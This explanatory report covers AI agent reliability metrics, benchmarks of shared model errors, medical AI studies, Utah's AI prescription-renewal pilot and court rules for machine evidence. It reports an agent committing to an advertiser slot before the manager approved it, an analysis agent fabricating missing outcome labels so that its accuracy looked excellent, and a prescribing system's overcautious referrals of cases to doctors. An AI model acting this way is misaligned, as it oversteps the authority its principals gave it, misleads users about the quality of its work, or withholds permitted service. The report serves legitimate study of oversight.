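Robustness is accuracy under altered conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. If rewording the instructions reduces an agent's accuracy from 80% to 72%, its robustness to rewording is 0.9. Rabanser and colleagues also measure robustness to faulty tools and to changes in how data are laid out.

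Predictability is about whether an agent's confidence is a good guide to its success. One part of it is calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success. Rabanser and colleagues sort an agent's N answers into groups by confidence. If group b has n<sub>b</sub> answers, with average confidence c<sub>b</sub> and a share y<sub>b</sub> of them right, then

calibration = 1 − Σ (n<sub>b</sub>/N) × |y<sub>b</sub> − c<sub>b</sub>|

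For example, an agent that reports 80% confidence in every answer and gets 60% right scores 0.8. FLAT scores a perfect 1 because it always reports 95% confidence and is right 95% of the time, but this doesn't help someone find its 50 errors.

Discrimination is the chance that a system was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, usually with ties counted as half. FLAT scores 0.5, no better than tossing a coin. SIGNAL scores about 0.92 if it has only two levels of confidence.

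For safety, Rabanser and colleagues multiply the chance that an agent breaks a rule, such as changing a booking without permission, by the average severity of the violations. They keep the result out of the overall reliability score because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic the other 1%. Their severity weights are 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high, so one high-severity violation counts as much as four low-severity ones. On that scale, SIGNAL, with 5 missed heart attacks, would still look safer than FLAT, with 45 unnecessary scans, so a clinic would have to choose its own weights.

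### An experiment with 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026 on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve searching the web and working with files. In τ-bench, agents deal with simulated airline customers. The researchers used 26 of its 50 tasks because the others contained mistakes. Each agent did every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions in five ways, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users, changed details such as date formats, and made tools fail at random. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100.

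Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents that completed a task on one run often failed it on another, even though the researchers had turned off deliberate randomness wherever the model allowed them to. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of approaching a task.

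Agents coped well with faulty tools, but several did noticeably worse when the same request was reworded. One would expect a human assistant to have more trouble with the faulty tools than with the rewording. The result for tools is weaker than it looks, because the test introduced a fault into 20% of calls but retried them automatically, so only about 2% failed permanently.

Calibration improved noticeably in newer models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. These models had become better at estimating how often they fail, but not at recognising which tasks they had failed. The doctor needs the second ability more because she is deciding about one patient.

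The experiment covered only two benchmarks, with one set of supporting software for each. Another language model judged whether the agents had broken rules. The confidence scores came only from asking the agents, and most users have no other way to get them either.

A perfectly accurate system is also reliable, and for other systems, accuracy sets a minimum for consistency. An agent that is right 95% of the time can't have a consistency score below (2 × 0.95 − 1)², or 0.81. But that minimum still allows differences as large as the one between SIGNAL and FLAT.

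### Late-2026 models on repeated runs

Newer and more capable models still vary between runs. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a day's work in simulated organisations, with other language models as their colleagues. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) reports repeated attempts at engineering problems, and *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) covers programming tasks in unfamiliar code.

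| Test | Model | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barres and colleagues, 100 tasks, 3 runs | GPT-6.2 Astra | 84% | 50% |
| *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, 25 tasks, 3 runs | GPT-6 Astra | 25 | 25 |
| | GPT-6 Sol | 24 | 16 |
| *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, 5 runs | Claude Opus 5.5 | 47 | 9 |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 36 | 15 |

In the programming test, Claude Opus 5.5 is the better choice for someone who can run several attempts and check them, while GPT-6 Astra is better for someone who needs a single attempt to be right. *OpenGameEval* (2026), which tests agents on building video games, reports that success rates are about 31 percentage points lower when all five runs must succeed than when at least one must.

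GPT-6.2 Astra solved 68.2% of the office tasks on a single run. If its chance of success had been the same on every task, it would have solved about 32% of them in all three runs and about 97% at least once. It actually solved 50% in all three and 84% at least once. This means some of its failures recur on the same tasks, so an employer could learn to expect them, while the rest vary from run to run.

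Barres and colleagues also sorted the agents' failures by type. On average, agents passed 92.8% of technical checks but only 61.3% of those that called for discretion or fairness. In one task, GPT-6.2 Astra played a television programming director whose schedule change had displaced an advertiser's show. In two of three runs, it offered the advertiser a new slot before the sales manager had agreed to one. Letting agents reason more reduced their failures to act by 30%, but their failures to hold back by only 10%. Generally more capable models did much better on most checks (a correlation of 0.87), but only slightly better at keeping confidences (0.30).

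These rates would probably be higher in an ordinary office, because Barres and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed during development. They also had 54 professionals do the same workdays. The average agent did better than the professionals on everything except discretion.

A model's behaviour can also change from week to week. Researchers altered engineering problems to make them impossible. Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the 30 flawed versions in three runs, but only 12 in a later run. According to *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, the data can't show whether the model behind the name had changed or whether its behaviour varies more than the first three runs suggested.

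### Errors that systems share

If two reviewers each miss 5% of serious illnesses and their errors are unrelated, they will both miss the illness in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of seriously ill patients, or 25 out of 10,000. Two copies of one model with the same 5% miss rate may both miss the same 500 patients.

In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each passed 451 of 555 tasks but failed on partly different ones. All three failed on 34 tasks, compared with about 4 if their failures had been unrelated. The two OpenAI models shared 65 of their 104 failures, while Claude Sonnet 5 shared 50 with each of them. Someone already using GPT-5.5 would therefore catch more of its errors by adding Claude Sonnet 5 than by adding GPT-5.6 Sol, even though the two have the same score.

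Models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. On one large set of multiple-choice results, two models that were both wrong would have picked the same answer 12.7% of the time by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that every pair of models agreed more often than this. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. The last finding may be partly due to mistakes in the answer key, which could account for some of the questions that strong models still get wrong.

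Comparing models in pairs can underestimate how often a whole group will fail together. Suppose three models answer the same four questions, each gets two wrong, and each pair has exactly one wrong answer in common. All three might fail question 1, and each might also fail a different one of the others. Or one model might fail questions 2 and 3, another 2 and 4, and the last 3 and 4, so that all three never fail the same question. The pairwise figures are identical, but in the first case no method of choosing among the models' answers can get question 1 right.

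Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers and found that all of them failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics questions, or 5.2%. Their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. With only 17 such questions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. On difficult science questions that required a written answer, the rate of shared failure was 12.7%. A clinic could not get the right answer to any of these questions by consulting more of the models.

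### Severe errors in medical advice

Severity matters most in medicine. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice. Twenty-nine doctors, most of them specialists, rated how much good or harm each of 4,249 possible actions would do to the patients. The researchers then compared these ratings with the advice of 20 language models and four medical tools that look up sources before answering.

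Following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37%, so even the worst system was better than no advice. No patient received the advice, so these figures are experts' judgments of potential harm.

More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as leaving out an urgent test. A system that recommended less could therefore make fewer wrong statements but be more dangerous.

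Wu and colleagues then ran a randomised study in which 101 doctors wrote treatment plans with and without AI help. The doctors scored higher with the help, but still lower than many AI systems did alone, and they often left out good recommendations that the AI had made. If they had included those recommendations, the joint plans would have been better than either the doctors' or the AI's.

An error profile can also show how to fix errors. *AusClinBench* (2026) tested models on current Australian clinical policy, with and without the relevant clause provided. In 20.1% of cases, a model was wrong without the clause and right with it, and in 2.4% it was wrong both times. Most of the errors made without the clause therefore came from missing information, and a hospital could prevent many of them by giving the system the policy.

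An earlier version of the test put the second figure at 5.5%. When the researchers looked at those errors, they found that models had often given the right answer in different words, for example "the entire limb" where the answer key had "entire_limb". A system's recorded errors may therefore partly reflect how its answers were marked.

### The same question in different words

An accuracy score can't show whether a model relied on the right evidence, so *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tests how medical models behave when the questions change.

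In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in 68 multiple-choice medical questions with "None of the other answers", which a clinician confirmed was now the right choice. All six models did worse. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 93% to 84%, and Llama 3.3's from 81% to 43%. Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models relied partly on recognising familiar answers.

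That is probably right, but the test doesn't isolate it. People also find it easier to recognise a right answer than to rule out all the wrong ones, and no doctors took the altered questions for comparison. The models date from early 2025 or earlier, and the two built to reason at length were the least affected.

The doctor's patients don't come with answer options. In *Green Shielding* (2026), hiding the options reduced accuracy by 22.2% on one medical benchmark and by 3.9% on another. Adding a sentence expressing anxiety or telling the case in the patient's own voice had smaller effects.

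Some rewordings may change a case's medical meaning, since a symptom can mean something different in a woman than in a man. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) therefore compared only the versions of a case for which most clinicians gave the same recommendation. Changing the patient's gender or tone still made models less accurate at deciding how urgently patients needed care, usually by nearly as much as before this restriction. Wu and colleagues likewise found that every model did worse on medically equivalent versions of their cases, though the performance of tools that look up sources fell less.

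A model can also change its answer too little. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) reports that when researchers made damaging edits to medical questions, the 14 models tested changed their answers in only a minority of cases. Corrupting the models' written reasoning didn't affect their accuracy. Robustness scores don't reveal this fault, since a system that ignored the patient's notes and always diagnosed high blood pressure would score perfectly on both consistency and robustness to rewording. Testers could expose the fault by following Queloz and Beckmann's advice to change details that should matter as well as those that shouldn't.

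### When the reviewer can't see the error

SIGNAL's advantage over FLAT depends on a cardiologist recognising the errors among the 100 uncertain answers. If she caught only half of those errors, about 28 errors would remain instead of 5.

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals at a large technology company delegate a data analysis to an AI agent. The participants had half an hour to build a model that predicted which employees would leave a company. The data didn't record who had left, as the instructions pointed out, so they had to find a reasonable substitute.

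Left to itself, the agent made up the missing facts from the same data it then used to predict them. This is like assuming that employees who work late have left, then concluding that working late predicts leaving. The resulting model has a reported accuracy of 90% or more, but it provides no information about who actually leaves. Fifteen people produced a trained model, and 11 of the models had this flaw. None of those 11 people noticed, though 4 were experts in data analysis.

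People who delegated more finished more of the task but understood less of what the agent had done. One designer completed every required part but couldn't answer any questions about how the model worked. People who trusted AI more at the outset were more confident in their results, but their results were no better. One participant had AI agents criticise each other's work, but they also missed the flaw, as one might expect of agents that make the same errors.

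This was a small study of one task at one company, done under a tight time limit, and Ma and colleagues present its findings as hypotheses. But the flaw is a good example of an error that is easy to miss. The notebooks looked finished and the accuracy looked excellent, and seeing that the accuracy figure was meaningless required understanding how the model worked.

### How far an error profile can replace understanding

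For ordinary patients, a detailed error profile gives the clinic most of what it would want to learn from knowing whether the system understands. It can show which answers to review, what the system tends to leave out, and which second opinion would catch mistakes the system misses. If the profile includes tests that change the facts of a case, it also measures part of understanding directly.

But someone has to decide how to sort the errors. LOOK-UP's errors about falling objects, for example, would seem random to someone who sorted them by the object's weight, because they depend on whether the time was in the table. Knowing to sort them by that requires some idea of how the program works.

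A profile of wrong answers also leaves out right answers that a system reached through unsound reasoning, so it gives no warning of patients for whom the system's shortcut won't work. Pan and colleagues count such answers as failures of reasoning, and they count a referral to a person as a success when the system recognises that it can't support a conclusion.

The man in the clinic may be such a patient. SIGNAL's confidence could help his doctor because it is about his case rather than an average. But she should first find out which errors SIGNAL failed to mark as uncertain. If all 5 were in patients with rare diseases, she should put little weight on its confidence in a diagnosis of amyloidosis, even though its confidence was an excellent guide for nearly everyone else.

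## How medicine and the courts decide whether to rely on AI

Hospitals have long had to rely on people whose work they can't fully check. Each year they take in new doctors with good exam results and almost no track record, and a few years later those doctors treat patients alone. Courts have a similar problem when a party calls an expert whose subject nobody else in the courtroom knows. Both have procedures for this and are now trying to adapt them to AI.

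### How doctors earn independence

In 2005 the Dutch medical educator Olle ten Cate suggested that supervisors should decide which tasks they would trust a trainee with, rather than whether the trainee is competent in general. He called these tasks entrustable professional activities; examples include giving a routine anaesthetic and handing patients over to the night team. On each task, the trainee moves through five levels: watching, doing the task with a supervisor in the room, doing it with a supervisor who can come quickly, doing it alone with someone looking over the work afterwards, and supervising others. The same trainee might work alone on pneumonia but still need a supervisor in the room for heart failure.

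Supervisors consider more than a trainee's success rate. Ten Cate and Carrie Chen listed five qualities in 2020: capability, reliability, integrity, humility and agency. Humility includes knowing one's limits and asking for help. A trainee alone on a ward at night will eventually meet a patient unlike any they have seen, and the supervisor at home needs to be confident that the trainee will phone.

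Some supervisors also test understanding directly. In a method that ten Cate and Reinier Hoff described in 2017, the supervisor and trainee discuss a case the trainee has just handled. The supervisor asks what the trainee did, checks that they know why it works, and asks what could have gone wrong. The last question, which tests understanding most directly, is what the trainee would have done if the patient had been different.

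These judgements may not be very accurate. In the American study of newly trained hospital doctors, supervisors' final ratings didn't predict deaths among the doctors' patients. The conversation would also be a weaker test of a language model, because its fluency proves little. However, a hospital can run the same case through the model again with one fact changed to see whether its answer changes.

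### Proposals to license AI

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical software as a device with a stated use. This suits a program that reads mammograms but is awkward for a language model that will discuss any symptom. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025), Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania and colleagues therefore proposed licensing such systems more as states license clinicians. In 2026, Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel also argued for a clinician-style licence. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, Bressman points out that medicine standardised its training to protect patients from unproven practitioners, and thinks AI systems that work like clinicians need common standards too.

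Officials are considering licensing medical AI. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for its medical board, lists licensing as one of four possible long-term models. Under that model, the FDA would evaluate a system's training, the state would monitor it through a "digital residency", and the state's licensing division would police it afterwards. Lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

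The comparison with doctors is imperfect. An American medical licence is so broad that in principle it allows a psychiatrist to remove an appendix. Psychiatrists don't do this, partly because hospitals wouldn't let them and partly because they know they would do it badly. A language model may have no such sense of its limits, so ten Cate's scheme, which gives permission for particular tasks, is safer to copy than the licence.

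Licensing also depends on the holder staying much the same from one year to the next. A developer can replace a model overnight, so a regulator would have to decide which updates cancel the licence. A careless doctor harms only that doctor's patients, while a fault in a licensed system could affect patients across the country on the same day. But the developer could also correct the fault everywhere at once, which no medical board can do with careless doctors.

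The American College of Physicians (2026) holds that AI should complement doctors' judgement, not replace it, and opposes letting a system renew prescriptions on its own until independent evidence shows that this is safe. Someone who favours licensing AI systems could agree, since a good licensing scheme would require that evidence. They would still disagree with the College about who should be responsible for the decision once the evidence was available.

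### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah has gone further than any of these proposals by letting an AI system do part of a doctor's job. In January 2026 a system made by Doctronic began handling requests to renew prescriptions. It covers about 190 common drugs for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It can't prescribe a new drug, alter a treatment plan or handle controlled substances.

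A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle. The system checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database and asks whether the drug is working, what side effects the patient has noticed, what else they take, and whether their health has changed. It then either recommends renewing the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. Bressman told the Associated Press (via ABC News) that the state has in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human.

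The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out a three-phase plan that resembles ten Cate's levels.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
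| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Some published accounts of these terms differ from the signed agreement. The law firm Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation’s First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* puts the first review at 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, while the agreement sets it at 250 patients for the whole pilot. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of cases in phase two, but the agreement requires doctors to review every case in that phase and allows sampling only in phase three. The office's director can amend the plan in writing.

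The difference between 250 patients in total and 250 per class matters because the agreement's list includes both blood thinners and vitamin supplements, and success with one is poor evidence about the other. No failures in 250 patients rules out only failure rates above 1.2%, by the rule of three. The agreement sorts its drugs into at least nine classes. If the patients were spread evenly across nine classes, taking one drug each, each class would have about 28 patients, and no failures in 28 patients is compatible with a failure rate of about 10%.

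### The early results

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal for about 72 of every 100 requests and passed the other 28 to a doctor. The first doctor to review each recommendation agreed 91% of the time. In the other 9% of cases, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors accepted the renewal in 97% of cases, according to Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), leaving about two of the 72 that neither accepted.

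Doctors agreed with 69% of the system's decisions to pass a case on and thought the other 31% were overly cautious. The state's AI office called this overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. But one of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. If it does, the 97% figure will apply only to the system before the change, and someone will have to check that the new approvals are as safe as the old ones.

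The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, who may well have been scrupulous but work for a company that wants the system to succeed. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of a commentary from March, criticised the pilot for having no plans for independent evaluation. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

Some of the state's other evidence is reassuring. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months in, reports no serious safety incidents. Doctronic analysed the cases in which its doctors disagreed with the system and rated the risk in each as moderate at most. But outside testers found weaknesses that someone deliberately misusing the system might exploit.

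### The call for suspension

In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, because the doctor has to consider doses, side effects, new drug interactions and whether the treatment still works. They said patients who renew without such a check may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

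The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. This answered the immediate worry well, since nobody was yet getting a drug based on the system's decision alone. The response was weaker on the board's argument about what a renewal involves, which concerns the later phases.

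Two weeks later, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy conceded much of that argument in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The pharmacy database lists the drugs a patient has collected, but a full medical record might also show falling kidney function, a recent pregnancy or a hospital's decision to stop the drug. The office accepted that such information matters most in treating long-term illness, which is what the pilot does.

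The office still recommended encouraging patients to share their full records rather than requiring it. Pharmacists in most states can already give emergency refills based on a dispensing history, and busy clinics often approve renewals with little review. By one estimate, 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so a requirement might exclude many of the people who would benefit most. The comparison with current practice is fair up to a point, but the memorandum also notes that a pharmacist may know the patient and can see them in person.

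By about August, seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in phase one, and the state and the board had set up a joint working group. The agreement was for twelve months from October 2025 and could be extended once, by up to a year, so any prescriptions the system renews in late 2026 depend on that extension. The published results all come from phase one, so they can't show how the system does when no doctor checks a renewal before the patient gets the drug.

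### Why agreement is weaker evidence than outcomes

A doctor can agree with the system and both can be wrong. Suppose the man in the clinic had asked such a system to renew his diltiazem, a blood pressure drug on Utah's list, a year before he became short of breath. Cardiologists usually avoid diltiazem in cardiac amyloidosis because it can worsen heart failure. But his record listed high blood pressure and he felt well, so the system would probably have recommended renewal, the reviewing doctor would probably have agreed, and the case would have counted as a success.

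The reviewers in Utah judged whether each renewal was appropriate given the information the system had gathered. If the system failed to ask about something important, the reviewer might have had no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

The 97% agreement rate is also generous, because a second doctor reviewed only the cases the first had doubts about, which could raise the rate but never lower it. Suppose two doctors would each wrongly accept 30% of unsafe renewals, independently of each other. The chance that at least one of them would accept an unsafe renewal is then 51% (1 − 0.7 × 0.7), so a standard that needs only one doctor's approval is much easier to pass than either doctor's judgement alone.

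According to the state's slides, reviewers agreed with the system about as often as with each other. This suggests that many of the disagreements were ordinary differences of opinion among doctors. But two doctors might disagree over whether a blood test can wait a month, while the system might disagree with both because it missed a dangerous drug interaction. Because equally frequent disagreements can carry very different risks, it was sensible to rate the risk of each one. These ratings can't cover cases in which everyone made the same mistake, because those cases don't appear as disagreements.

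Patient outcomes would reveal some of those cases. The Swedish mammography trial tracked cancers that appeared after screening, so its result didn't depend only on whether radiologists agreed with the AI. Utah could randomly offer the system to some patients and let others renew as usual, then compare the two groups' blood pressure, hospital admissions and missed doses. It would need the comparison group because an ordinary clinic might also have renewed the man's diltiazem.

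Such a trial might well favour the system. The memorandum cites an estimate that 125,000 deaths a year in the United States are associated with patients not taking their medicines as prescribed, and quick renewals could prevent some lapses. The state had no robust evidence of such benefits when it published its status page, because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases. Serious harm from a renewal is rare and slow to appear, so a good trial would need thousands of patients. Measuring agreement first is reasonable because it takes five months instead of several years, but it can't show whether patients benefit or are harmed.

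### Error rates in court

American judges have to decide whether an expert's evidence is reliable enough for a jury to hear. The leading case is *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which two families claimed that a drug for morning sickness had caused their children's birth defects. Their experts relied on animal studies, chemical comparisons and a reanalysis of earlier data. Lower courts rejected this evidence because other scientists didn't generally accept the method. The Supreme Court ruled that general acceptance was no longer the sole test and replaced it with a broader inquiry.

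Judges can consider whether anyone has tested the expert's method, whether it has been peer reviewed, its known or potential error rate, whether there are standards for applying it, and whether other experts accept it. The Court meant these factors as a flexible guide, so a method can be admissible without satisfying all of them. Federal Rule of Evidence 702, which governs expert testimony, also requires the expert to have applied the method reliably to the facts of the case, so testimony can be excluded if the expert misapplied a generally reliable method to a particular patient.

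The error rate is the factor closest to a track record, but courts haven't always insisted on it. In 2016 a council of scientific advisers to President Obama found only two good studies of fingerprint examiners, whose evidence courts had accepted for about a century. Allowing for chance, examiners could wrongly declare a match as often as once in 306 cases in one study and once in 18 in the other. Courts went on admitting fingerprint evidence. Excluding an AI system merely because its error rate is uncertain would be inconsistent with this, though the better conclusion may be that courts have been too lenient with fingerprint examiners.

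Experts also face cross-examination, which can test understanding much as ten Cate and Hoff's conversation does. A lawyer can ask a cardiologist whether she would have reached the same conclusion if the scan had been normal. In *Matter of Weber*, a 2024 New York case, an expert witness had used Microsoft's Copilot to check a calculation of investment losses, but he couldn't remember what he had asked it or explain how it reached its answer. The judge had court staff put one simple investment question to Copilot on three computers, and it gave three different figures, from about $948,000 to just over $951,000. The differences were small, but they gave the judge a reason to want to know more about the method than the witness could tell him.

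### A dog named Aldo

In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the Supreme Court considered a detector that can't explain itself, a police dog named Aldo. Aldo's handler stopped Clayton Harris's truck, and Aldo signalled that he smelled drugs at the door handle. The officer found none of the drugs Aldo had learned to detect, but he found ingredients for making methamphetamine. Some weeks later he stopped Harris again. Aldo signalled again, but the officer found nothing of interest.

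Florida's highest court held that the police had to produce records of how often Aldo, a drug-detection dog, had been right and wrong in the field. The US Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It reasoned that field records are misleading because if a dog misses drugs in a car, the police usually don't search it and nobody learns of the mistake. An apparent false alarm may also be a correct response to drugs that were in the car earlier. Tests give better evidence than field records because the trainers know where the drugs are. If a genuine organisation has certified a dog after such tests, a court can presume that its signal justifies a search, unless the defendant shows otherwise. The defendant can argue, for example, that the tests were too easy or that the handler gave the dog cues.

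This is close to pure reliabilism, since nobody asked what Aldo understood about drugs. The Court was also right that a field record can be worse evidence than a controlled test when some errors go undiscovered, as they do when nobody notices an AI system's missed diagnoses. But controlled tests can also mislead. In 2011 Lisa Lit and colleagues had 18 dogs and their handlers search rooms containing no drugs, after leading the handlers to expect some. Only 21 of 144 searches ended without a false alarm. A dog that responds to its handler could pass every test in which the handler knows where the drugs are, just as an AI system could look accurate if the notes it was given already contained the doctor's suspected diagnosis.

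The decision also concerned only whether the police had good enough grounds to search. A search is a way of checking, so it requires less evidence than a conviction, just as testing for amyloidosis requires less evidence than treating it.

### Proposed Rule 707

The other side can question an expert who relies on an AI system's output, but has nobody to question if a party offers the output by itself. In August 2025 a federal advisory committee published a proposed rule, Rule 707, to deal with this. Machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness would have to satisfy Rule 702 if a human giving the same evidence would have to. The proposal exempts simple scientific instruments, and the committee gives a thermometer as one example.

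Supporters think that without the rule, a party could avoid the test for experts by offering a computer's answer without an expert, and jurors might give that answer more weight than it deserves. In its draft note, the committee suggests that judges consider whether the system's training data represent the people involved in the case, and whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances. Those are good questions because they would stop a party from using a high average score to support an answer about an unusual case.

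The Justice Department's representative on the committee voted against publishing the proposal, and the department considered the existing rules sufficient. Other critics fear that parties would read the rule as permission to do without an expert if the machine is good enough, which would encourage the practice the rule is meant to control. A judge would probably still need an expert to explain whether the system was reliable, so the rule might not save anyone any work. It is also unclear which instruments count as simple. A thermometer does, but whether a phone's location record or a hospital's automated blood analyser does could be disputed at length.

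After the public comments, the proposal went back for further study in 2026 instead of moving toward adoption, and the committee was due to return to it at its autumn meeting. Rule 707 is not in force, so federal judges still have to handle machine-generated evidence under the existing rules. The critics are probably right that the rule's wording needs work, but evidence from a source that nobody can cross-examine will become more common whatever the committee does.

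### What supervised trials leave untested

The trainee, the dog and Utah's system all have to do a limited task under supervision before anyone relies on them more widely. Someone then monitors their work, and a person is supposed to be responsible for it. This is a sensible way to limit harm, but each of these safeguards can be weaker than it looks.

Reviewing only a sample of renewals misses most rare errors. Suppose that in phase three Utah's system handles 1,000 renewals a month and makes one dangerous mistake in every 1,000. Doctors reviewing 10% of renewals would find one about every ten months, and those reviewing 5% about every twenty. Complaints and pharmacists might reveal some of the missed mistakes sooner.

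The responsible human may also have little to do with the decision. Under the agreement, the state won't discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal the system authorised, if the doctor never dealt with the patient. The doctor who first prescribed the drug gets no alert, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), though the pharmacy database records the renewal. Patients can still sue Doctronic, but its terms of service denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May the state's AI office proposed deleting the denial and lifting the cap for these renewals. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't yet settled who is responsible.

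The understanding that helps limit the task is mostly that of the people who set the limits. After doctors and pharmacists raised concerns, the AI office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. It also proposed that the system ask patients on blood thinners about signs of bleeding and send anyone who reports one to a doctor. The experts knew what the drugs do, so they could predict where a renewal might go wrong without waiting for a run of failures.

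The agreement comes close to testing the system's own understanding in one place, where it requires doctors reviewing cases in the first two phases to evaluate the quality of its "clinical reasoning". But the phase-one benchmarks are how many requests the system approves, how often doctors agree with it, and whether the prescription reaches the pharmacy. None of these measures reasoning, and the agreement sets no pass mark for any of them.

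Utah could apply Queloz and Beckmann's test with fairly little work before phase three. Doctors could take 100 past requests that the system approved, add to each a recent fall in kidney function or a new drug that interacts with the one requested, and see whether the system now passes the case to a doctor. They could also change only the pharmacy in each request, which should not affect the system's decision.
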